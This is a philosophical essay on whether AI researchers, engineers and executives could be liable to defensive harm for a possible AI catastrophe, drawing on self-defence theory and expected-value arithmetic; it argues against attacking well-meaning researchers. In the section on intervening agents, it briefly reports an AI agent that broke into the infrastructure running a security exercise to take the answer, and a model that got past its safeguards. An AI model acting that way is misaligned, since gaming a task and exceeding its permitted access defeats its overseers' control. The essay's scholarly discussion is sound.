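For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from around the world in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, revising their estimates after reading one another's reasons. Assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Their average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, was 21.5 per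 cent. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe above 5 per cent for all 24.

A catastrophe in this survey means something like a million deaths, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, or comparable damage to things such as democratic institutions, so the figures are not estimates of human extinction, and some of the outcomes they cover may involve no deaths. They are expert judgments, not observed frequencies, and the panel included people who don't build AI systems. But given these figures, a researcher in 2026 would find it hard to say, as the caller could, that nobody would have thought of the danger.

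Someone can know that AI is dangerous without knowing that her own work is. A doctor who treats an infectious disease knows that the disease could kill thousands, but she doesn't think that treating it is dangerous. Otsuka's condition is about the danger of what the person herself is doing. The researcher would meet it if she realised that her training method might fail, or might help her firm build a more powerful system than it otherwise could. If she has only read that experts are worried about AI, she may not meet it.

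Burri's test supports the same conclusion. Calling the researcher careful assumes that she had something to be careful about. If she had a duty to check whether her method made systems harder to control, and it did so in a way her checks missed, the harm would come from the danger she had to guard against. She would be more like the driver whose engine startled the heart patient if the harm came from something no researcher had reason to check for.

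She might also have considered the danger and sincerely concluded that it was negligible. Otsuka's wording suggests that she would then be unaware of it, and so not responsible. She could still be responsible under McMahan's wording if training powerful AI systems is a type of activity that people can see to be risky. But her work can be described both as training AI systems, which sounds risky, and as making them safer, which does not, so it is not obvious which type of activity it belongs to.

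The objection that the victim also took a risk does little to help an AI researcher. Most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe have never trained an AI system, so they are more like Bazargan's villagers than like other drivers. Other AI researchers do impose similar risks, but McMahan's example of the two drivers suggests that even they might be allowed to defend themselves if her work, and not theirs, had gone wrong.

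### Trying to make things safer

Unlike the man driving to the cinema, the hypothetical researcher is trying to reduce the danger. On McMahan's account, she keeps her rights if her work is justified on the facts. The harder case is a researcher who reasonably but mistakenly believes that her work makes AI safer.

McMahan discusses an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident and is about to hit a pedestrian. He thinks the driver is liable, though most people will hesitate to say so because we want ambulances on the road. Getting to the accident isn't important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian, so given the facts, the ambulance driver has no more justification than anyone else. McMahan also sees no principled place to draw a line between him and the ordinary driver, because there are cases in between, such as people taking a child to the doctor or a sick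 dog to the vet.

The lack of a sharp line isn't a strong reason to treat the two ends of the scale alike, particularly for someone who thinks liability comes in degrees. Frowe suggests that a paramedic may differ from an ordinary driver because the community has appointed paramedics to carry out duties that the rest of us have towards one another. A researcher at a government safety institute might make a similar argument. It would be harder for the hypothetical researcher to do so, because no one has appointed their private firm to carry out such duties.

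Tadros describes a clearer exception, in which someone makes a significant sacrifice and risks harming you in order to protect you from something worse. She can't ask you, but you would agree if she could, and you will be much better off than she is whatever happens. Tadros thinks she isn't liable if things go wrong. The researcher resembles this person in one important way, because she is trying to protect the same people her work might harm. But her firm presumably pays her, and it is possible to ask the public, many of whom might say no.

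Her good purpose doesn't make her work a duty either. The parent in Christie and Tadros's example had to act at once or leave a child to a murderer. Unless the researcher was the only person who could prevent a disaster, she could have taken another job without failing anyone. By Burri's standard, she could probably also have avoided the risk without making her own life much worse. But Burri requires people to know in advance what they may lose through their choices, and nobody told the researcher that she might lose her right not to be attacked if she took the job.

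If she realised that her method might make things worse, she isn't an innocent threat like the caller or the woman in the well. If the method endangers people, she would be at most a minimally responsible threat. She still isn't culpable, because she took care and had good evidence that her work would help. On Ferzan's view, she therefore keeps all her rights. On McMahan's view, she may have lost her right against a harm that would save her victims, and Bazargan's followers would add that she can't be liable to as much harm as a culpable person would be. People who hold these views could agree about what she knew and did, and still disagree about whether a blameless choice can make someone lose a right against harm.

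## Whether researchers pose the threat or are distant causes of it

Someone who thinks the careful driver is liable could still deny that the hypothetical researcher is liable, because many other people's decisions come between her work and any catastrophe.

In simplified form, the chain from research to catastrophe has six links:

1. A researcher finds a better way to train AI systems.
2. Engineers use it in a training run, the long computation that produces a new system.
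3. The firm decides to release the system.
4. Users decide what to do with it.
5. The system does something, perhaps without anyone having asked for it.
6. People die or suffer some other serious harm.

Four people are on this chain. The author published a general training method ten years ago that almost everyone in the field now uses. The engineer is working on the firm's current system. The safety researcher is the hypothetical researcher, whose newer method went into the same system. The executive approves the release. All four mean well and have taken reasonable care.

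Suppose that an AI system will kill people unless someone stops it, and that a person can be liable without being to blame. Researchers' liability may still depend on whether they pose the threat or are distant causes of it. Most of the arguments below come from disputes about which civilians an army may attack, so any conclusions drawn from them about AI are inferences.

### Arrow-makers and informers

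The simplest defence of all four is that only direct threats are liable. David Rodin and Adil Ahmad Haque have held views like this, at least about liability to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample called Arrows. Annabel makes arrows and passes them to Annika, who dips them in poison and passes them to Andy, who shoots them at Victim. Victim can defend herself only by shooting Annabel or Annika. If only direct threats are liable, neither Annabel nor Annika is liable. This is hard to believe, because they seem no better than Andy.

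Haque thinks that someone who wrongly breaches a duty is liable only to as much harm as she should have accepted to avoid breaching it. He thinks we must accept death to avoid killing an innocent person, but not to avoid contributing to a killing that someone else carries out. So a person who only contributes can't be liable to be killed, though she may still be liable to lesser harm. To deal with cases like Arrows, he makes exceptions for people who carry out a killing together and for people who control the killer like a tool.

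Frowe thinks these exceptions are too narrow. She imagines a man who has discovered that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman in their attic and is about to tell the Nazi authorities. He won't take part in the raid and doesn't control the officers, but it is hard to deny that the woman is permitted to kill him if she has no other way to survive. Haque could say that the informer acts together with the officers. But then civilians who knowingly make weapons for an unjust war would probably count as acting together with the soldiers, and Haque wants to protect those civilians.

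So being far from the killing doesn't protect people from liability if they know what they are helping with. Annabel knows where her arrows are going, and the informer knows what will happen to the woman. An arrow-maker who reasonably believed that she was supplying an archery club would be in a very different position. The four people in the AI case are more like this arrow-maker, although they have probably heard warnings about where their work could lead.

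### Giving up the code to the safe

Kai Draper and Adam Hosein defend a more modest asymmetry between direct and indirect threats. They think indirect threats can be liable, but that it takes more to make them liable, because enabling someone else to cause harm is easier to justify than causing it yourself. Two cases, based on one of Draper's, illustrate this. In Gun 1, Bad Guy will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. In Gun 2, Bad Guy's gun is locked in a safe, and he will kill you unless you tell him the code, which will let him shoot an innocent person himself. Many people think you may give up the code but not fire the gun. If people who act with justification can't be liable, you could be liable for shooting the innocent person but not for giving up the code.

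This could help the safety researcher. Suppose her method will contribute to 100 deaths but prevent 150 others. Preventing 150 deaths may not justify killing 100 people yourself, but it might justify work that lets other people's decisions lead to 100 deaths. The engineer and the executive could make a similar argument if the system has large benefits, such as new medicines.

However, the asymmetry doesn't help an enabler who lacks a justification. Someone can accept that enabling is easier to justify than killing and still hold that an unjustified enabler is as liable as an unjustified killer. Gun 2 is also unusually favourable to the enabler, because you give up the code to save your own life. Nobody is threatening the engineer's life, and few people would say that you may sell the code to a murderer because you need the money.

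### Hosein and Frowe on later choices

Hosein also argues that other people's later choices can reduce your responsibility for a harm. When civilians make bombs, politicians, officers and soldiers still decide whether to use them to kill. He thinks that enough intervening choices can leave a civilian with too little responsibility to be liable to be killed, even if the war is unjust.

Hosein accepts that one later decision by someone else isn't usually enough to remove an earlier contributor's liability. If a man lends a gun to a friend who has said he will commit a murder, the lender is liable. Hosein also thinks that a later choice counts for less if the person didn't make it freely. If a Nazi officer orders a mayor to shoot a citizen and threatens to kill more people otherwise, the mayor's choice hardly reduces the officer's responsibility.

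Frowe replies with two versions of a case. Ten people find a small fire in a house and decide to make it bigger, knowing that the owner is trapped inside. In one version, they stand in a line and pass logs to the person nearest the fire, who throws them on. In the other, they stand in a circle around the fire and each throws logs on it. On Hosein's view, the person in the line who is farthest from the fire is less responsible than the person nearest it, and in a long enough line some people wouldn't be liable to be killed. Frowe finds it absurd that the owner's right to defend herself could depend on whether the ten people stood in a line or a circle.

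Frowe thinks that people near the start of a chain often seem less liable for two other reasons. First, they are usually less able to foresee the harm. A shop assistant who sells a gun that someone later uses in a robbery knows much less than a friend who lends the robber a gun for the purpose. Second, others usually have more time to prevent the harm in some other way, so harming these people is less likely to be necessary. She denies that either reason depends on the number of people involved. A relay team may be more likely than a single runner to get the baton to the finishing line, even though more people have to do their part.

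Frowe's argument is persuasive about the people with the logs, but they all know that the owner is inside. Her explanation makes it easier to defend people who act in good faith. If foreseeability matters and distance doesn't, the author could escape liability because nobody ten years ago could have predicted this system. That defense doesn't cover the engineer and the executive, who know what the current system can do. The safety researcher may understand the dangers better than either, but she expected her method to reduce those dangers.

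In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016; formerly Bazargan) asks whether a person's conduct is worse because it makes use of what someone else did earlier. He imagines a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, but also wrongs the worker by turning his mistake into a contribution to damage that the worker may now have to pay for.

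In the same way, an executive who wrongly released the system against the safety researcher's wishes could wrong her as well as the system's victims. Bazargan-Forward thinks that, other things being equal, this extra wrong makes the person who acts later liable to more harm. It wouldn't remove the safety researcher's own liability, just as the worker still owes the owners something if the vandal escapes.

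### Whether an AI system can be an intervening agent

The later agents in these cases are all human. An AI system may also do things that nobody chose, and the four people might argue that its conduct comes between them and the harm. Whether this is a good argument depends on what something must be like to count as an intervening agent.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Bazargan-Forward quotes, describe the principle that courts apply. A later act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if it meets these conditions:

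- A second person does it freely, deliberately and knowing the relevant facts.
- The second person isn't acting together with the first.
- The second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

Even some of the humans in the chain may not meet these conditions. An executive who takes reasonable care and approves the release in good faith neither intends the harm nor recklessly risks it, so the approval wouldn't relieve the engineer or the safety researcher. They would have a better defence if the executive had intended the harm or been reckless.

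A user who deliberately uses the system to kill people is more likely to meet the conditions. But legal writers are reluctant to let developers rely on this as a defence. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a user's malicious instructions can displace the developer as the legal cause of the harm, but holds that a developer who negligently made the system easy to exploit may still bear some legal responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow the defence only when someone used sophisticated means to bypass the system's safeguards. These proposals concern legal responsibility, not liability to defensive harm.

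The system itself might count as an intervening agent, because current systems choose their own means and act on what they find out. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes an AI agent that was supposed to solve a computer security exercise but instead broke into the infrastructure running it and took the answer. If acting deliberately only means choosing an effective way to reach a goal, the agent acted deliberately. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that we normally hold people responsible for what they control, and that AI which makes and carries out decisions without human intervention can break this link. On Hosein's view, even a limited kind of agency might reduce the responsibility of people earlier in the causal chain.

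The case against treating an AI system as an intervening agent is that such an agent takes over responsibility, so it must be able to bear it. Philosophers traditionally require a responsible agent to act freely and to understand its intentions and their consequences. Many would add that it must be able to recognise that an action is wrong and avoid it for that reason. An AI system can produce a good essay on why murder is wrong, but this doesn't show that it has duties or that anyone could reasonably hold it to account. If you open a tiger's cage, you can't escape blame by saying that the tiger chose whom to attack. *Operational Agency* treats AI in much the same way. If a developer builds a high-risk system, any harm the system later causes is a result of that risk, not of an independent cause.

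*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns of perverse incentives if the people behind an AI agent can escape legal responsibility by pointing to its autonomy. Those incentives are a good reason for courts to reject the excuse, but they aren't evidence about whether AI systems are responsible agents.

For current systems, "no" is the more plausible answer. They can plan, but Hart and Honoré's principle requires a person, and it is hard to see how a system could relieve anyone of responsibility that it can't bear itself. Answering "yes" also wouldn't help to distinguish the four people, because the system acts after all of them.

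The four people could still say that nobody could have predicted what the system did. This doesn't require the system to be an agent, since lightning can be unpredictable too. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the probabilistic behaviour of language models strains the legal idea of foreseeable harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes someone who builds a tool around an AI model, with the best safeguards available. A user later replaces the model with a much more capable one, which gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The author's position is close to the toolmaker's. The engineer can less plausibly say that the harm was unforeseeable, because he or she is working on the very system that will cause it.

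If the system isn't an agent, the causal chain from the humans to the harm is shorter. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classifies AI incidents by who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. There might have been a person who approved each act, a person who only watched but could intervene, or nobody. An organisation counts as being "in the loop" only if a person reviews each case, so approving a release isn't enough. If nobody reviews what the system does, the executive or a user may be the last responsible person before the harm. Haque's exception for people who control a killer like a tool might then apply. But it would apply most clearly to a system that does what its controller wants, and people fear a catastrophe partly because advanced systems might not do that.

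### A litre of water each

Cécile Fabre and McMahan have argued that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed. Fabre thinks someone who tightens screws on a tank engine contributes too little, while someone who drives a truckload of munitions to an armoured division might contribute enough. If she is right, perhaps most people who work on AI also contribute too little to be liable to be killed.

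A case called Bathtub suggests otherwise. Bad Guy wants to drown Victim in a bath and offers $20 to anyone who will help. While he holds Victim down, 110 Helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to kill. No single Helper makes any difference to whether Victim dies. But it is plausibly permissible for Victim to kill at least one of them if he must do so to escape.

The Helpers' small contributions don't exempt them from liability, but they are taking money to help drown someone. It would be much harder to justify killing a plumber who had filled a tank that morning without knowing what Bad Guy would do with the water. So Bathtub is good evidence against a general exemption for small contributions, but weak evidence that innocent people who make small contributions are liable.

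Whether a causal contribution can be small is itself disputed. Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* that we measure contributions in two conflicting ways, by how close a cause comes to being enough for the result and by how close it comes to being indispensable. Suppose a dish is mostly black beans, which other beans could have replaced, with a little cilantro, which no other herb could. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which ingredient contributed more, and concludes that causes don't contribute to different degrees. If she is right, all four people are simply causes of the catastrophe, and none of them can escape liability by pointing to the size of their contribution. Tadros argues that even if contributions do come in degrees, the degree makes no difference to liability.

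Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, try to give the idea a precise meaning. They start with a group of causes that are jointly enough for a result, where none of them is redundant. For each cause, they ask how probable the result is in the circumstances, given that cause alone. They then divide this probability by the total for all the causes in the group:

contribution of cause A = P(result given A) ÷ sum of P(result given each cause)

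For example, suppose a drunk driver crashes in the rain. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given his drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, his drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent, and the rain about 18 per cent.

Applied to AI, the measure surprisingly makes a researcher's contribution depend on how likely others were to make the same discovery, even if her work is the same. Suppose that the safety researcher's discovery and the executive's approval are together enough to cause the catastrophe. Given her discovery, there was a 30 per cent chance that he would approve the release, and so a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. If she hadn't made the discovery, someone else probably would have, so given his approval the chance of catastrophe was 90 per cent. Her contribution is then 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent. If instead hardly anyone else could have made the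 discovery, and the chance of catastrophe given his approval was only 10 per cent, her contribution rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent.

Beebee and Kaiserman accept results like this. They think that even the person tightening screws could make a large contribution, if the job needed a specialist and he noticed the loose screw by chance. The truck driver's contribution could be small if many other drivers were ready to take over. Distance in time doesn't matter on their measure either. If you light a slow fuse and the bomb goes off days later, you have still contributed a great deal to the explosion. So the researcher can't claim a small contribution just because ten years have passed. A better argument would be that somebody else would soon have discovered the same method.

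Against Sartorio, they reply that there may be more than one legitimate measure of contribution. The question of who contributed more would then sometimes have no answer, but that wouldn't show that it never makes sense. They claim only that people who think the size of a contribution affects liability need a way to measure it. Someone who wanted to use their measure to decide whom to harm would have to know how likely other people were to do the same work, and outsiders would rarely know this about an AI firm.

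### Having contributed and being able to stop it

Beebee and Kaiserman distinguish how much someone contributes to a danger from how much harming her would help to avert it. People who say that civilians do too little to be liable sometimes mean that killing them would do little to stop the war. But someone can contribute a lot to a danger that harming her would no longer avert, and the person able to switch off an AI system may have contributed nothing to the danger it poses.

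Bathtub shows the difference too. If Victim kills one Helper before she pours, the other 109 can still supply more than enough water, so killing her can save him only in some other way, for example by frightening the rest into leaving.

McMahan calls a person potentially liable if she is responsible enough for a harm to be liable, but harming her wouldn't prevent or repair it. She becomes actually liable only if harming her would help to do one or the other. The author is at most potentially liable, because the method has been public for ten years and nothing anyone does to the author will stop others from using it. The safety researcher is in a similar position once the firm has her method. The engineer may still be able to slow the work down, unless a colleague can easily take over. The executive is the most likely of the four to be able to prevent the harm, by refusing to approve the release.

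However, having this power isn't enough to make someone liable. A government inspector might also be able to stop the release, but that alone wouldn't make her liable.

### Blank cartridges and a sleeping lookout

Some philosophers deny that a person has to contribute to a threat to be liable. In *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Christie imagines six riflemen about to wrongly execute a prisoner of war. Only two of the rifles contain real bullets, and none of the riflemen knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and if he harms any of them, the others will be scared enough for him to escape. If liability requires causation, the four without real bullets are mere bystanders. The prisoner would have to let himself be shot rather than kill one of them, even if they were the only ones he could hit. Christie finds this very hard to accept, since all six are doing the same thing.

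McMahan and Otsuka compare risk-taking with gambling, arguing that it is no more unfair for only some risk-takers to end up liable than for only some gamblers to lose. Christie replies that a gambler in a casino knows what counts as losing and roughly how much he can lose. Nobody told the riflemen that they would lose their rights if they had a real bullet. The comparison could equally support a different rule, under which a risk-taker becomes liable if harming him turns out to be the victim's best way to survive.

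Christie makes this point to discredit the comparison, not to recommend the rule. The rule could make a careful researcher liable because of a system to which she had contributed nothing, if she had done similar work elsewhere and harming her would somehow stop the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty. Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, who can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's hit man and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. Many people think he may do so, although each would be used to block a threat that only the other caused. But if people can be liable to harm that averts threats they didn't cause, it is hard to say where their liability ends.

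In a summary also titled *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Christie concludes that combatants are liable if they are morally responsible for trying to contribute to an unjust war. None of the four people in the AI case is trying to contribute to a catastrophe, so this doesn't apply to them. The riflemen, by contrast, all know they are taking part in an execution, even though they don't know who has the bullets.

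Christie thinks people can also be liable for failing to act. He imagines a senior officer who could stop a junior officer from executing a prisoner, but chooses to watch. Christie thinks the prisoner may shoot the senior officer if this is the only way to escape. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* has a similar case, in which Abel could stop a cart rolling towards Vicky by pressing a button, but doesn't bother. An executive who learned that the released system was killing people, and who could easily shut it down, would be like Abel if he left it running, though he would no longer be acting in good faith.

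Liability based on complicity is harder for well-meaning people to escape. Bazargan (2013), in *Complicitous Liability in War*, describes a criminal who recruits five people to rob a bank and tells them that the plan includes killing the witnesses. One of them, J, is the lookout, but falls asleep. The robbery would have gone ahead without a lookout. Someone who has overheard the plan can save the witnesses only by shooting J, which will make the others give up. Bazargan thinks this is permissible because J, despite contributing nothing, intended to play a part in the robbery and is therefore liable for what the others foreseeably do to further its aims. Bazargan applies this reasoning to soldiers who join an unjust war and never fire a shot. Critics reply that an intention that causes nothing isn't enough to make anyone liable.

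The engineer, the executive and probably the safety researcher also share an intention to play their parts in producing the firm's next system. But the catastrophe isn't part of their plan, whereas killing the witnesses was part of J's. It also wouldn't further the firm's aims, since it would kill the firm's customers. The author doesn't even share the intention to produce the system, and may never have heard of the firm.

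Bazargan exempts soldiers who act under duress but not those who sincerely believe in their cause, so researchers' good faith isn't a complete answer to his argument. But those soldiers intend to help kill people and are mistaken only about whether the killing is justified, whereas researchers don't intend to help kill anyone.

The comparison is closer if the release itself is wrong, for instance because the firm knows that the system is too dangerous. People who knowingly took part in the release could then be complicit in imposing the risk, even if their own work made no difference. It isn't obvious that the safety researcher would escape complicity because she was only trying to limit the damage. A doctor who went along with the bank robbers to treat anyone they shot could offer the same defense, and he might still be complicit.

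The executive might be responsible in another way, because he decides what other people do. Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, discusses Bazargan-Forward's later view that one person can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of another's action. This view would apply to an executive who made his staff serve a wrongful purpose, but not to one whose purpose was innocent. Accountability here also means deserving resentment, and perhaps punishment, which is different from being liable to defensive harm.

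### Verdicts on the four roles

The table applies each view to the four people, still on the assumption that the system will kill and that blameless people can be liable. "May be liable" means only that the person's place in the chain doesn't rule out liability. It doesn't mean that anyone may harm them.

| View | Author of the old method | Engineer | Safety researcher | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
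| Only direct threats are liable to be killed | Not liable to be killed | Not liable to be killed | Not liable to be killed | Not liable to be killed, unless he controls the system like a tool |
| Enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it | Not liable if the method's benefits justify publishing it | Not liable if the system's benefits justify the work | Not liable if the method prevents enough harm | Not liable if the system's benefits justify the release |
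| Later human choices reduce responsibility | Probably not liable to be killed | Less responsible than the executive | Less responsible than the executive | May be liable, since only users choose after him |
| Distance is irrelevant, but foreseeability matters | Probably not liable | May be liable | May be liable if she could foresee that her method might do harm | May be liable |
| Small contributions exempt people | Exempt if others would soon have found the method | Exempt if colleagues could easily have done the work | Exempt if the firm had a good substitute | Probably not exempt if the release depended on him |
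| Causation has no degrees, or they don't matter | Can't appeal to a small contribution | Can't appeal to a small contribution | Can't appeal to a small contribution | Can't appeal to a small contribution |
| Making an effort to contribute to a wrong is enough | Not liable on this ground | Not liable on this ground | Not liable on this ground | Not liable on this ground |
| Complicity is enough | Not liable on this ground | May be liable if the release is wrong | May be liable if the release is wrong and she shares in it | May be liable if the release is wrong |

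## From a certain killing to a probability of catastrophe

So far the argument has assumed that the AI system will kill people unless someone stops it. Nobody who worries about a real researcher knows that this will happen. Thomson acknowledges that her argument doesn't settle cases where the harm is only probable.

This gap matters more in the AI case than in the truck case. Someone being chased around a meadow by a truck can be nearly sure of what will happen next. The hypothetical researcher's critics have to guess whether her firm will use her method, whether the resulting system will be dangerous and whether the safeguards will fail. Even if each of these had a one-in-ten chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. The critics would also have to judge whether her method made the disaster more or less likely.

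### The same work in two futures

Suppose the researcher finishes her method today. The firm might try it for a month and drop it, or it might go into a system that kills people. Her work, intentions and evidence are the same in both cases.

On a fact-relative view, she was never a threat in the first future. Anyone who harmed her to prevent a catastrophe would have wronged her, however good his evidence was, and would owe her compensation. Thomson's argument fits this view because it requires that the person *will* kill. If a defender thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the researcher will kill, he can conclude at most that there is a 30 per cent chance she has lost her right, not that she has lost 30 per cent of it.

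On an evidence-relative view, whether a defender may act depends on what he had reason to believe. The view's main attraction is that it can guide a defender who can't tell the two futures apart. It doesn't help him to hear that he may act in one and not in the other. But this concerns how he should decide, and perhaps whether to blame him. It doesn't show that the researcher has lost the right not to be harmed. Even Ferzan requires that the person really is culpable, and as McMahan describes her view, a defender who is reasonably mistaken about that culpability has only an excuse.

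It is also unclear whose evidence counts. The researcher has good evidence that her method makes AI safer, and a critic might have good evidence that it doesn't. If each is judged by their own evidence, he might be permitted to attack her and she might be permitted to fight him off.

The fact-relative view also has a difficulty, because it assumes there is already a fact about which future will happen. If the future depends on choices nobody has made yet, there may be no such fact, only probabilities, and even someone who knew everything that could be known would have to rely on them.

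### Whether a risk wrongs people before any harm occurs

A critic could avoid predicting the future by arguing that the researcher violates people's rights now, just by exposing them to a risk. Philosophers disagree about whether we have rights against "pure" risks, which never result in harm. Lazar points out in *Risky Killing* (2017) that most people think it is wrong to drive through a housing estate at 60 miles an hour, and worse at 150, even if nobody gets hurt.

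Lazar explains this by our interest in security, which means avoiding wrongful harm reliably rather than by luck. People whose survival depends on luck have less control over their lives. They are also worse off because others aren't disposed to take care not to hurt them. He thinks we plausibly have a right to security, though his argument doesn't depend on our having one.

If there is such a right, the researcher might violate it even if the firm drops her method. But it would have to be a right against risks that are too high or too poorly justified, because every driver and surgeon would violate a right against all risks daily. To apply it to the researcher, we would therefore need to know what good her work does. Lazar also measures the wrong by the risk that the person sincerely thinks she is taking, and the researcher thinks she is making people safer.

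Even if her work did violate a right to security, it would be hard to justify much defensive harm. Imposing a tiny risk of death is a much smaller wrong than killing, so it would justify much less force. And if the wrong is the exposure to risk itself, much of it may already have happened by the time the firm has her method, and defensive harm can't prevent that part.

### Eight thousand expected deaths

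The danger might seem too great for such details to matter. Suppose a critic believes that the researcher's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average over the possible outcomes, and none of them involves exactly that many. Her work will almost certainly have no effect on whether humanity survives, but there is a tiny chance that it will be decisive.

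Now suppose the critic is only 55 per cent confident that her work raises the risk, and thinks that otherwise it lowers the risk by the same amount. The net expectation is

(0.55 × 8,000) − (0.45 × 8,000) = 4,400 − 3,600 = 800.

| Confidence that her work raises the risk | Net expected deaths from her work |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 |
| 55% | 800 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 45% | −800 |

We can't conclude that the researcher is liable from the number of lives at stake, whether it is 8,000 or 800. Eight hundred is still a lot of people, though, and many philosophers would turn a trolley onto one person to save five.

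The same arithmetic would apply to almost anybody who has contributed even slightly to AI. Someone who raises the chance of extinction by one in 8 billion causes one expected death. The electrician who wired the firm's offices or the teacher who taught the researcher mathematics might have done that. If one expected death were enough to make a person liable to be killed, the number of liable people would have no obvious limit.

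The calculation works the same way even if the person harmed has nothing to do with the danger. If harming a passing stranger would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, that would also save 8,000 expected lives. Bowen and Goodrich use a similar comparison to distinguish liability from a lesser-evil justification. If someone is liable, we should harm her rather than an uninvolved person when harming either would prevent the threat. The expected deaths give us no reason to harm the researcher rather than the stranger, so at best they support a lesser-evil justification.

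The last row of the table is a problem for the critic too. If his confidence falls from 55 to 45 per cent, stopping her would lead to 800 more expected deaths, and by his own reasoning he should protect her. It is hard to believe that she gains or loses a right not to be attacked when someone else's guess shifts by ten percentage points.

A one-in-a-million chance also means that her work will almost certainly make no difference to whether people become extinct. She could still contribute to a disaster that would have happened anyway, like the people who each poured a litre of water into the bath. But someone who attacked her because her work might make the difference would almost certainly be attacking a person whose work would not have done so.

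Tomlin (2019), in *Subjective proportionality*, argues against having uncertain defenders simply compare the harm they expect to do with the good they expect to achieve, and begins to develop a more sophisticated calculation. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, discusses two other ways of dealing with uncertainty about killing. The first is a threshold like the one in criminal trials, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The second builds rights into decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when you don't know what will happen.

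A threshold like that would rule out killing the researcher at 55 per cent confidence, whatever was at stake. But Lazar thinks thresholds face insurmountable obstacles and decision theory is more promising. A decision theory that included rights could give weight to the possibility of killing someone who has kept her right, in addition to the weight it gives to the loss of her life. The critic would then have to say how much weight to add, and he can't work that out from the figure of 8,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both articles among the work on defence under uncertainty, along with Haque's book on law and morality in war.

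### Why being confident isn't enough

A critic might be far more confident than 55 per cent. Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, argues that even very high confidence can be the wrong kind of reason for using force, and compares two mistakes. In Stalker, Alex follows Dahlia at night, stops when she stops and then rushes at her in an alley. She uses a stun gun on him, but he only meant to frighten her. In Testimony, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that Alishan intends to assassinate her. She uses a stun gun on him when he comes over to shake hands, but the source was wrong.

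Neither man was a threat, though both women had strong evidence that they faced one. Yet most people think that Alishan has a serious complaint and Alex doesn't. Bolinger's explanation is that Alex behaved in a way that people recognise as a sign of attack, while Alishan only held out his hand.

Bolinger's deeper explanation is about fairness. If everyone relied on their own judgment, the people who cared least about hurting the innocent would be the quickest to use force. The danger would then fall on more cautious people and on groups that others distrust. A society therefore needs shared rules about which behaviour entitles others to assume that they are under attack. On her account, everyone must know that such behaviour makes a person vulnerable to defensive force, and people must usually be able to avoid it without undue burden. The defender must also have made a reasonable effort to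 find better evidence, and must have no evidence against taking the behaviour as a sign of attack.

By this standard, someone who has read experts' warnings about AI is in the dignitary's position, but with a worse source. Her source was talking about Alishan himself, while the warnings are mostly about AI in general and don't mention the hypothetical researcher. Taking a job at an AI firm isn't a recognised sign of attack either, and it would be hard to make it one, because Bolinger thinks we can't demand that people give up permissible projects central to how they see themselves. A critic could reply that building AI isn't permissible because it violates people's rights, but that assumes what he needs to show.

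In another of Bolinger's cases, a woman uses a stun gun on a black man at a cash machine as he reaches for his wallet. She knows that black men commit most robberies at cash machines in that neighbourhood. Bolinger thinks she wrongs him, because he could have avoided alarming her only by staying away from the machine or hiding who he is. The researcher's case is much less clear, because she chose her profession. But the critic is also relying on facts about a group, and he can infer little from them about what one member will do.

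Some philosophers think people can be liable for merely appearing dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at somebody and shouts "Time to die!" Clark thinks the prankster isn't liable, but that she loses any right to complain, fight back, have others defend her or receive compensation. Neither view applies to the researcher, who isn't pretending to be a threat and sincerely says her work makes people safer.

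### When the defender becomes the threat

In Mistake, the homeowner loses his rights because he attacks a harmless man. A critic who uses force against the researcher in the false belief that he is defending humanity is in the same position, because he is threatening someone who has done nothing to lose her rights.

On most of these accounts, the researcher may defend herself against the mistaken attacker, strangers may help her, and he may not fight back. Otsuka, McMahan and Quong would hold him liable for the same reasons they would hold the homeowner liable, and Thomson would say that he is about to violate the researcher's right. Only Ferzan would say that he isn't liable if his mistake was blameless, and even she wouldn't consider his attack justified.

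It would be hard for the critic to object, because his case against the researcher began with the claim that people can be liable without being to blame. If that claim applies to her, it applies much more easily to him, because he is a direct threat, no one else's choices come between him and the harm, and the harm he is about to do is close to certain.

The critic wouldn't have been mistaken if a catastrophe really had been coming, but he may never find out whether one was. The homeowner can learn within minutes who was at his door. If the critic stops the researcher and no catastrophe follows, he will probably conclude that he prevented one, although there would also have been no catastrophe if she had been harmless all along.

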